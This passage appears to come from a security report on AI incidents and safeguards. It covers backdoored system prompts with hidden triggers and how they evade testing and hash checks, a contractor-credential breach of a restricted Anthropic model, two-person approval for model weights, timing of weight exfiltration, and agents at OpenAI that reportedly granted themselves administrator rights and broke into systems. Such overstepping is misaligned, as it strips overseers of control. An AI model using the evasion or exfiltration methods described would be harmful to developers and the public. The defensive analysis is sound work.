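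A company could instead leave the prompts unsigned and watch for strange answers, for example by regularly sending the chatbot forbidden questions, as suggested earlier for the insurer. Such tests catch crude edits, but a careful attacker can evade them.

In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) altered one component of an AI system at a time, such as its model, tools or system prompt, and had several kinds of evaluator judge the answers. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, accepted 99.4 percent of the answers from systems with an altered prompt and 99.7 percent of those from unaltered systems. The rates are close partly because the researchers chose alterations that mostly left the tested answers correct.

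Their more worrying experiment used a prompt with a hidden instruction that took effect only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message. On ordinary questions, a 7-billion-parameter model with this prompt made the same decisions as the original every time. On 58 questions with the trigger, 81 percent of its answers were harmful, compared with 48 percent for one other model and 100 percent for a larger one. All the models were small by 2026 standards and the tasks were artificial, but a more capable model would probably follow a hidden instruction at least as well.

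The paper also shows a limit on how well testing can detect an altered system. Let ε be the average difference between the original and altered systems' answers on the test questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. After N random tests, any method that looks only at answers has a probability of flagging the altered system that is at most N × ε higher than its probability of raising a false alarm on the original. Suppose someone adds an instruction to Lilli that affects one question in 10,000. With 500 random test questions, that difference is at most 500 ÷ 10,000, or five percentage points. If the test questions never include the trigger, running more of them does not improve detection.

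In the main experiment, comparing hashes of the components detected every alteration, no matter how rarely it affected the answers. But a mismatch doesn't show whether a change is harmful. Merely rephrasing the prompt also produced a mismatch, so a person still has to review each one.

It also covers only the files on its list. When Su and colleagues put the hidden instruction in the chat template, the text that formats messages for the model, all the hashes on their list still matched, and 86 percent of the triggered answers were harmful. McKinsey would therefore need to sign the template and every other fixed text that reaches the model.

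Some of the text Lilli uses can't be set in advance. Lilli answers from passages of McKinsey's research, and CodeWall says the agent found 3.68 million of them. Anyone who can rewrite those passages can mislead consultants without changing a prompt. CodeWall also counted 384,000 AI assistants on the platform, too many for a central team to review if each has its own instructions. McKinsey could sign the firm-wide rules and treat employees' instructions as user data, and the serving system would never let that data replace the signed rules.

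### Single compromises that would still defeat it

Whoever controls the signing key can make any prompt pass the check. The key should therefore stay in a dedicated device or service that never releases it, and changing the rules for signing should require two people. *BadEngram* lists control of the signing key as a weakness of its own check, along with malicious files that the producer signs and changes made after the check.

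An attacker can also get a bad file signed without stealing the signing key. In July 2025, someone used an access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to the repository of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the code automatically went into an official release and failed to run only because it contained a syntax error. If the release process had signed whatever was in the repository, the signature would have certified the intruder's code as genuine. The signing service should therefore independently verify that a second person approved the exact text, though a careless approver can still let a harmful sentence through.

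The serving system is the other weak point. Someone who can change its software can remove the signature check, replace the public key with their own, or alter the prompt in memory after the check. McKinsey would have to protect that software with the same review and start-up checks Google uses for its programs. It could also run a separate monitor, under an identity that the serving system's administrators do not control, to compare the prompt in use with the approved one. The monitor would have to capture the prompt on its way to the model if an intruder's software could send it a false copy.

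## Outsiders' access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor, 2026

Less than six weeks after CodeWall's agent got into Lilli without a credential, a small group of outsiders reportedly used a contractor's credential to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. The safety policy they got around was a rule about who could use the model, so they did not need to change a prompt or a filter.

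### The restricted release and the Discord group

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that in testing the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, across every major operating system and web browser. It could also write working attacks. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for one overnight and had it by morning. Anthropic therefore offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations could use it for defensive work.

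The list of organisations is short, but David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, said in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that thousands of their employees probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen. Outsiders could not check who had access because Anthropic published no full list. Tech Brew (2026) noted that CISA, the US agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, was reportedly not included.

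On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private Discord channel had gained access to the model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. The channel's members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search GitHub and other sites for details that developers have left exposed. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. The group then guessed Mythos's online location based on how Anthropic had named the locations of earlier models. Slashdot reproduces much of the Bloomberg story under the same title.

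Those naming habits had been exposed by a breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that other intruders had got into Mercor through a compromise of LiteLLM, the gateway software. Anthropic could have done little about LiteLLM, but the Mercor breach was public before Mythos came out. Hart (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, argues that Anthropic should therefore have expected somebody to try the guess.

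Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment and had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. On 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access, so its access lasted at least two weeks. Anthropic does not appear to have published the vendor's name, the results of its investigation or when it cut the group off.

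### What rests on one anonymous source

Almost every detail of the method comes from one person, who asked Bloomberg for anonymity for fear of reprisal. Gizmodo's reconstruction shows that this person is the contractor whose access the group used. The contractor was well placed to know how the group got in, but also had an obvious interest in making the access look harmless.

Bloomberg viewed documentation and screenshots, and the group gave it a live demonstration. This is good evidence that the group could use the model in April, but it doesn't show how many people used it or whether they kept to harmless tasks. The source said they chose tasks such as building simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. The source also claimed that the group could use "a slew of other unreleased" Anthropic models, but nobody has confirmed this publicly.

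Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) and Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) later alleged that the group exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to authorised contractors. Both rely on Bloomberg's story, but the passages from it on Slashdot describe the source's own permission and do not mention shared accounts. The claim may be right, since vendors do share accounts, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the rest.

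Accounts also differ on who found the breach. A security executive quoted by Information Security Buzz credited Anthropic with detecting and containing it. Hart writes that a reporter uncovered it, which fits better with Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report".

It is unclear which credentials were used, and that affects the choice of remedy. This was insider misuse if the contractor let friends in using a personal permission, but closer to theft if the group took keys that a team of contractors shared.

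### A rule enforced by another company's credentials

Anthropic's rule allowed selected organisations to use Mythos for defensive security work. Software can't check this rule, because a credential shows neither who is using it nor why. An outside vendor largely decides who gets its credentials and how carefully to protect them. The Next Web attributes the failure to this gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. According to the source, one contractor's credential was enough to bypass the rule, and nobody else had to approve the access.

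The press focused mostly on the guessed address, but the permission probably mattered more. Saltzer and Schroeder held that a secure design should not depend on attackers being ignorant of it, so the system should have refused the group even when it guessed correctly. Anthropic could have given Mythos a less predictable name with little effort, which would have slowed the group down, perhaps by weeks. But thousands of legitimate users knew the real name, and any of them could have passed it on.

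To refuse an unauthorized request, the service has to check both that the credential is genuine and that its holder may use the particular model requested. If Anthropic's service checked only that the contractor had permission to use unreleased models in general, anyone with access to one of them could reach all the others by changing the name in the request. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, said that the group reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". Fry was commenting from outside, but this would also explain the claim about the other unreleased models, and it would mean that the contractor's access was much wider than the job required.

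It is also possible that the vendor was supposed to test Mythos. In that case, the service may have been right to accept the credential, and the failure was that people outside the project were using that credential.

If the vendor used shared accounts, Anthropic's logs would have identified the vendor but not the person. The vendor would also have had to replace the shared key for everyone each time a contractor finished a job, which companies tend to put off because it interrupts the other users' work. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) therefore advises companies to handle contractors' departures, and the keys and addresses of preview models, as rigorously as their own live systems.

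Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident that summer, in which a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation set-up let Claude models reach the internet and break into real systems. Nobody misused a credential, but Anthropic was again depending on controls that another company ran.

### Permission for one model and one task

The most effective safeguard would probably have been to require separate permission for each model and refuse access by default. When Anthropic put Mythos online, no credential would have worked until somebody added its holder to the model's access list. If the contractor's job did not include Mythos, the group's guess on 7 April would have produced only an error message. This would have added little work, since Anthropic had to decide who could use the model anyway.

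If the vendor was testing Mythos, the contractor might have been on the list. Anthropic could then have limited the contractor's permission to the task. A contractor who runs a fixed set of test questions doesn't need to converse with the model. The vendor could have a program submit the questions and return the scores, so the contractor would have no way to ask for a website. This would also have stopped the access, but it doesn't suit every evaluation. Someone looking for unexpected dangers has to be free to type unexpected prompts, and a permission that allows this also allows casual use.

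### Credentials bound to a person and a device

An ordinary API key works for anyone who has a copy. To prevent this, a company can issue each contractor a laptop with a security chip that holds a private key and never releases it. At login, the service sends the laptop a random number, the contractor gives a fingerprint or PIN, the chip signs the number, and the service checks the signature. The service should also require a signature on every later request. Otherwise, the contractor could log in and send a friend the temporary token that the service issues.

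With such credentials, the version of events in Hackread and Security Boulevard would have been very unlikely, because a shared key copied from the vendor would not have worked on the group's own computers.

Credentials bound to a chip in the laptop would have done less against a willing contractor. Once the contractor's fingerprint is accepted, the chip signs a request for Mythos like any other, so binding does not limit access that is too broad. The contractor could also have shared the model by running a small program on the laptop that accepted friends' requests and forwarded them, much as Storm-2139 did with customers' Azure keys. The vendor can make this harder by blocking unapproved software on its laptops. Every request would also have been logged under the contractor's name, which might have deterred someone who already feared reprisal. Binding would therefore have prevented casual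 sharing, but it could not have guaranteed that the group stayed out.

Evaluators also run long automated tests at night, when nobody is there to touch a sensor. These tests need their own credentials, tied to a particular server and limited to the test. If the vendor issues an ordinary key instead, that key becomes the easiest one to copy.

### Approval by the vendor and by Anthropic

Under joint approval, a credential would work for Mythos only after the vendor confirmed that a named person was working on a project and Anthropic confirmed that the project needed the model. The approval would expire when the job ended. Accounts differ on whether the contractor was still employed at the time. If the job had ended, expiry alone might have prevented the access.

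With joint approval, a dishonest manager at the vendor would have to deceive a second company, as with Microsoft's approval of Azure customers. Joint approval would have stopped the access if the contractor's work didn't require Mythos and the service enforced the decision for each model. Without that enforcement, Anthropic could have rejected the contractor while the old credential still gave access to every unreleased model.

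Anthropic's approver would also know little about the vendor's staff. Anthropic can check whether the number of people fits the size of the project and whether each has a separate credential, but it must rely on the vendor to judge whom to trust. Joint approval also does not help if someone both companies approved later decides to share access.

### Detection by Anthropic

Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher whom Hart interviewed, pointed out that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models, which should have been easier than usual with so few authorised users. The criticism is fair, although it depends on what Anthropic was looking for. Monitoring for hacking attempts would have found nothing if the group really did build simple websites, but a series of such requests is unusual on a model reserved for security work.

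Security Boulevard recommends recording each API key's normal use and raising an alert when its volume, timing or behaviour changes. On Mythos's first day, there was no earlier use of the model to compare against. A system that set its baseline during those two weeks might have counted the group's activity as normal. Anthropic could instead have compared the contractor's activity with the same account's earlier work on other models, or looked for one credential in use from several places at once.

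A simpler check, which needs no statistics, would be for Anthropic to compare the accounts that used Mythos each day with the accounts it had approved. This would have exposed the group by 8 April if the contractor's account was not on the approved list. But if software can read that list, the company might as well use it to refuse requests from unapproved accounts.

Any of these methods would only have shortened the access, perhaps from two weeks to a day or two. The group had not copied the model's weights, so Anthropic could end the group's use of Mythos by revoking the credential, but it could not take back anything the model had already written. Anthropic's own engineers had obtained working attacks overnight, so a group that intended harm could have done the same before anyone read the alert. Refusing access is much better than detecting it this late, but detection is still needed for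 cases where an approved user shares their access.

Anthropic has since changed how it grants and supervises access, but has not publicly linked the changes to this case. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system introduced in September that automatically monitors for misuse under zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic does not keep the customer's conversations. This helps with customers whose traffic would otherwise leave little to examine, but the websites would probably not have counted as misuse.

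On 6 October Anthropic (2026) expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals advanced hacking capabilities with fewer requests blocked. Teams apply for one of three tiers according to their work, and Glasswing's members are moving into the Specialized Access tier. The tiers match access to the job more closely than a single list of organisations did. But every tier gives access to Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, and teams apply rather than individuals. Unless each team member has a separate credential, a contractor could still lend one to friends, who would also have fewer requests blocked.

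## Two-person approval for access to model weights at Anthropic

Revoking a credential can end access like the Discord group's, but it can't stop someone who has already copied a model's weights from using them. Anthropic therefore requires a second person's approval before an employee can access the weights.

### From a proposal to a working control

In July 2023 Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* called for "two-party control" of advanced AI systems. Nobody would have standing access to the systems that a company's live products depend on. Employees who needed access would ask a coworker for it, for a limited time and with a business reason. Anthropic compared this to vaults that open with two keys and to review rules in food, medicine and finance. It said that large technology companies already worked this way and that small AI labs could too. Anthropic was still introducing the controls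 itself.

The proposal covered every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model, which would include wherever a company stores its system prompts. Anthropic's later descriptions of two-party control are narrower and concern the weights.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous models. An October 2024 entry in the policy's public history lists the controls Anthropic was planning (Anthropic, 2026). To access model weights, an employee would need a hardware key, a justification and another employee's approval, and would receive only the permissions the task required. Researchers would get tools that worked without direct access to the weights, so fewer would need to request it. Anthropic also planned to divide sensitive assets into compartments by type.

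The plan took effect on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The standard protects the model's weights and aims to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explains that it had not established that Opus 4 needed the stricter rules, but could no longer rule this out. In its announcement, Anthropic cited more than 100 security controls and presented two-party authorisation as established practice at other security-conscious organisations.

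### One request, step by step

Anthropic has published only an outline of its approval system. An employee authenticates with a physical security key, gives a justification and gets a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission later expires. The example below uses common practice for the unpublished details. An engineer called Maya needs to find out why a model's weights load incorrectly on a new type of chip.

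1. *Request.* Maya asks to read one model's weights for two hours. She taps her security key, a small device that proves she has it with her, so a thief with only her password can't send the request.
2. *Reason.* She describes the fault and links to the report of it. The approver can check this now, and an investigator can later compare it with what she did.
3. *Approval.* The system forwards the request to people who may approve it, leaving out Maya. One of them reads it and approves it with a different security key.
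4. *Short-lived credential.* The system creates a credential that opens this model's weights and nothing else. Maya's everyday account never gains the permission.
5. *Restricted session.* She works on a machine inside the secure network, where she can run diagnostic tools but cannot send files out.
6. *Log.* The system records the request, both names and Maya's commands in a store that neither person can alter.
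7. *Expiry.* After two hours the credential stops working, and nobody has to remember to withdraw it. If Maya needs longer, she has to ask again.

A thief who has taken over Maya's laptop now needs her key, a believable reason and a colleague's approval. Monitoring is also easier when nobody has standing access, because security staff can treat any contact with the weights outside an approved session as suspicious.

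As with Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, Maya's colleague approves her access without knowing what she will do with it. Even if Maya is dishonest, her colleague will probably approve the request, because the fault is real. The restricted session has to stop her from taking a copy of the weights.

The approval rule also has to let some programs load the weights without individual approval. The servers that answer Claude's users load the weights whenever they start, and no colleague could approve each start. Anyone who can change the software on those servers could add a few lines that copy the weights elsewhere without filing a request. Anthropic therefore needs a second person to approve changes to that code as well. It requires extra reviews for some changes to repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure. Every change to those repositories must carry a cryptographic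 signature, and designated teams own the most critical parts.

Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files, which saves engineers' time. But if a reviewer relies on Claude's assessment, the change doesn't get a full second check, and an attacker could write it to get past Claude.

Whoever administers the approval system may also be able to exempt an account from it. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, so some ways around the controls existed when the standard took effect. Anthropic did not say whether any of them gave access to the weights.

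### The controls around the approval

A security key protects against fake login pages, a common way to steal passwords. The key signs a message that includes the address of the site requesting the signature. If Maya visits an imitation of Anthropic's login page, her key signs a message containing the wrong address, and the real site rejects it. The key does not help if malicious software is already running on her laptop, because the software can use her session after she logs in.

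Anthropic addresses this by allowing its laptops to run only approved programs, and a second product monitors those programs for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic says only that the combination blocks less sophisticated malware. That seems fair, because an engineer's laptop has to run programming tools, and an intruder can often use those instead of bringing in new software.

The 2024 plan also included decoys, such as fake model weights. Nobody at Anthropic has a work reason to open a fake file, so an alert from one is much less likely to be a false alarm than an alert for an unusual login. Anthropic listed decoys among its measures again in 2025 but did not mention fake weights.

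### How long it takes to copy a model

Anthropic considers its limits on outgoing data the most unusual of these controls. They restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Weights are large, so a low enough limit would make stealing them take days or weeks, and somebody might notice in that time.

Anthropic has not published its limits or the size of its models. A model with one trillion weights, each taking up two bytes, would fill a 2-terabyte (TB) file, and the time needed to copy it would be its size divided by the transfer rate. A thief with some computing power inside the network could first round each weight to half a byte, which would shrink the file to 0.5 TB but make the model's answers slightly worse.

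| Total rate at which data can leave | Full copy, 2 TB | Rounded copy, 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes a second (a fast office line, no limit) | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 231 days | 58 days |

The right limit depends on how quickly the security team reacts. If the team needs 14 days to notice and stop a transfer, the limit for this model must be below about 0.4 megabytes a second (0.5 TB ÷ 14 days). A company that detects transfers sooner can set a higher limit.

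The limit also has to apply to the total across all routes. If a company allows 1 megabyte a second from each of 50 machines, a thief who controls all 50 can remove the rounded copy in less than three hours.

A system that answers the public is harder to restrict, because its answers are outgoing data too. Suppose it produces a trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of a word, about four characters). That is roughly 4 TB of text, eight times the size of the rounded copy. A thief who hid pieces of the weights in just 1 percent of that traffic would finish in 12 and a half days. The company therefore has to check the content of what these servers send as well as the amount, and set a far tighter limit on researchers' machines, which need to send out less data.

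In 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound network traffic preliminary. It expected to lower them until a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of the company. Setting the limits had already required it to learn more about where its data went. It wrote that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. Network limits would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive, since a 2 TB drive fits in a pocket. Preventing that depends on locked server rooms and on machines that block writes to unknown devices.

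### RAND's five security levels

Whether these controls are adequate depends on who is trying to steal the weights. The usual scale comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which defines five security levels according to which attackers a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Approximate size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
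| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

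SL3 is the first security level that explicitly includes insiders as a threat, so a company at that level has to assume that one of its own employees may try to steal the weights. Defending against insiders is harder at SL4 and SL5, because a state can bribe or threaten an honest employee, or get its own agent hired.

Nevo and colleagues recommended that AI companies authorise fewer people to access the weights, gather all copies onto a few monitored systems and set up programmes to detect insider threats. For the highest security levels, they proposed physical limits on bandwidth, isolated networks, and hardware that lets people use a model but not read its weights. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data are an early version of the proposed bandwidth limits.

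Despite the similar names, ASL-3 is not guaranteed to meet SL3, because in 2025 Anthropic excluded from ASL-3's scope the insiders who were best placed to steal the weights.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy and described the change as a minor revision. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard covers. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

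"Sophisticated" here refers to permissions, not skill. The footnote defines basic insider risk as coming from someone without persistent or time-limited access to systems that process the weights. Sophisticated insider risk comes from someone who has persistent access or can request time-limited access. By this definition, an expert hacker in the marketing department is a basic insider. Maya is a sophisticated one because she can request time-limited access, even if she is bad at covering her tracks.

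Two-person approval applies to exactly the people whom the standard excludes. Anthropic built a control that makes theft harder for Maya, but did not promise sufficient protection against her. The exclusion is modest if only a few dozen closely vetted employees can request access, but it is not minor if most of the technical staff can.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. ASL-3 responded mainly to the risk that individuals or small groups with basic scientific training would use a model to make weapons. Such people are unlikely to have help from an Anthropic employee with access to the weights. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to limit how many employees have that access. It committed to further work on insider risk as it prepared for higher security levels.

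However, the exclusion is in tension with the standard's coverage of organised criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. Controls that are too weak to stop Maya may therefore be too weak to stop a criminal who takes over her account, though the criminal also has to obtain her security key and sound like her to a colleague.

### Staff in other companies' data centres

An outside critic made a more specific criticism in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude alongside Amazon and Google. The critic argued that this broke Anthropic's own policy, because the standard promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have commercial reasons to want a competitor's weights, and copies of the weights were in their data centres. The critic argued that a team at one of these companies could have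 unlimited physical access to the machines if an executive supported it, and that a competent team with that access could extract the weights.

The critic estimated only about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider such an attempt worth the risk in the next year. But they objected that Anthropic had promised protection against a whole class of attackers and should keep that promise as written.

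Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but would not discuss particular partners. This is consistent with the 2025 report, in which Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval for access.

Another Anthropic employee answered differently, saying the policy did not cover the scenario because people with authorised access at a partner company also counted as insiders. The critic objected that most readers would take "insider" to mean someone who works for Anthropic, and estimated that the wider meaning raised the number of excluded people from perhaps 50 or 100 to 2,000 or 3,000. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and thought most of the excluded people worked at Anthropic.

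The disagreement then narrowed. The employee had understood the exclusion to cover people authorised to access the weights, and could not explain why the footnote referred to systems that process them. On the employee's reading, a technician with physical access to a server but no permission to read the weights is still an attacker Anthropic promises to stop. The employee believed Anthropic was well protected against such people, but admitted not knowing every detail of how it had checked its partners' security. The exchange did not settle the technical question of whether someone who controls a machine can read the weights on it.

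### Keeping the weights from the machine's own administrator

Whoever administers an ordinary server can copy the model weights it uses, even if the company encrypts them on disk and while they travel between machines. The server has to decrypt the weights in its memory before it can use them, and the administrator can copy that memory.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent administrators from reading a model's memory while it runs. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with a key that never leaves the chip. The model's software runs inside this area. An administrator can start or stop the software, but gets only encrypted data when trying to read its memory. The graphics chips that do most of the calculation and their connection to the processor need similar protection.

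The weights reach this area encrypted, and the software needs a key to decrypt them. The processor first computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a different key, which the manufacturer built into the chip. A separate key service, run by the model's owner, releases the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the hash is on a list of approved software. If a data-centre administrator has added a line of code that copies the weights, the hash won't match and the weights stay encrypted.

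Two-person approval is still useful here, because anyone who can add software to the approved list can approve a program that exports the weights. Anthropic could require two people to approve every addition. Neither an administrator at Amazon nor an Anthropic employee acting alone could then use the list to export the weights.

The critic and the design's defenders disagreed about physical attacks. One defender cited Nitro servers, which Amazon built so that its own staff cannot reach customers' data. The security firm NCC Group examined the design and found no gap that contradicted this claim. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic itself, in a paper on confidential computing, had called for measures that data centres had not yet adopted.

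Research published in October 2025, shortly before the exchange, supports the critic's general point. It described an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, recovered secret keys from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors. The attacker has to open the server and control its software, which most thieves can't do but the critic's espionage team probably could. Confidential computing is therefore good protection against an administrator working remotely, but a company still needs cameras, locked racks and a second person in the room to guard against one who has physical access and a manager's approval.

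### Changes in 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) still described the new version as a voluntary framework. The company now publishes reports on the risks of its models and a safety roadmap with detailed goals. By the summer the policy was at version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May. None of the changes Anthropic listed for the versions after 3.0 concerned insiders.

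The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the ASL-3 safeguards continue to apply to Anthropic's models and that security must now protect against insider threats. If that reading is right, the new policy reverses at least part of the 2025 exclusion. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. But the policy presents this as something everyone should have to do, not as something Anthropic will do alone. thezvi approved of the recommendation, but thought that Anthropic should be trying hard to meet its own recommendations and that the policy did not require this.

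Two-person approval is difficult to apply to a chief executive, because an engineer asked to approve the request may not feel able to refuse. The approver would need to be someone whose job does not depend on the chief executive, and the system would have to give the chief executive's account no special powers. The simplest solution is to give the chief executive no access to the weights, since running a company rarely requires it.

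The new roadmap also has a wider aim than the 2025 standard, whose ASL-3 security rules dealt with theft. In the roadmap, Anthropic says security must prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. Covering sabotage and manipulation would include the kinds of tampering alleged at ByteDance and bring Anthropic closer to the scope of its 2023 proposal.

More changes followed in August, after Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, strengthened identity checks on internal services and retired old ones. Anthropic also cut the number of human and automated accounts that could access weights or customer data, which matters more now that some automated accounts belong to AI agents. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic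 Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes this as a reduction in standing access to the systems that hold the weights and data. Some standing access therefore remained three years after Anthropic proposed that no person should have it. Some of that access may have belonged to programs, which the 2023 proposal did not mention.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic wanted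 "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) also reports that no specific security incident had prompted the decision.

This is an unusually direct admission that Anthropic did not consider its security good enough for its next model, but it doesn't show that two-person approval had failed. The only specific measure reported addresses a different weakness. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Anthropic is replacing other companies' software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal. An intruder who has tampered with a supplier's program can enter through an update, as happened at Mercor through LiteLLM, and doesn't need anyone's approval. Anthropic's own code will have flaws too, and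 fewer outsiders will be looking for them.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Amodei has said the delay will continue if progress by January is unsatisfactory. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished training one set of models and would have used its machines for later stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out because Anthropic has not published the standard it has to meet before pretraining starts.

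Amodei wants auditors to use simulated attacks to test how well AI companies protect their weights. The results would be far better evidence than any company's description of its own security. Anthropic's 2025 report mentions outside audits and simulated attacks but omits their results and the number of access requests that colleagues refuse. A very low refusal rate could mean that the engineers are honest or that approvers don't read the requests.

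### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, described earlier, relies more on keeping people away from the weights than on approving their access. The February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework adopts RAND's scale and matches security levels to what a model can do. It recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help with a chemical or biological attack, and SL4 for those that could fully automate AI research. These are recommendations for the whole field, so they do not establish how Google protects any particular model.

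OpenAI described a system much like Anthropic's in a 2024 account of its research infrastructure. Access to storage that holds sensitive weights requires approval from more than one party. An internal service called AccessManager sends each request to the approvers named in a policy, and can make the resulting permission expire. OpenAI's research network can send data only to destinations on an approved list. Unlike a limit on transfer speed, this control completely blocks transfers to servers that aren't on the list, but it doesn't slow a thief who can use an approved one.

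The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had since gone further with compartmentalisation. The company restricted knowledge of some projects to staff admitted to them, kept some technology on offline systems and used fingerprint scans to control entry to certain rooms. These measures would limit what one dishonest employee could learn, but they also prevent some colleagues from discussing their work with each other.

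Deutscher reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote on the day Amodei's essay appeared that their company had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. She does not say whether they also wanted the time to secure the weights.

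## AI agents holding internal access at OpenAI, 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI designed their approval rules for employees who ask to open model weights. In July 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI gave themselves administrator rights, broke into another company and took over a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. No employee had told the agents to do this, and no thief was controlling them.

### Why agents resemble insiders

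An agent is in much the same position as an employee, contractor or supplier's worker, because it starts work behind the company's defences with credentials the company gave it. Schuett (2026) argues in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* that traditional security controls are not enough for software that can improvise with legitimate credentials.

An agent's access can also be wider than most employees'. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, that uses agents for coding and research. Carlucci and colleagues consider the risk of losing control especially acute when agents can change the company's code and infrastructure, and perhaps the systems that train and test them. An agent with that much access could alter the test the company uses to decide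 whether to release it.

Companies also run many more agents than they hire people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts the number launched in the July tests in the tens of thousands in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Deterrence is little use against agents because, unlike the engineer later accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, they have no salary or liberty to lose.

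### From a shared credential to administrator rights

The July tests used ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and left off some of the safeguards on the models it offers customers to measure what the agents' models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted for them. Many agents shared a credential for the store.

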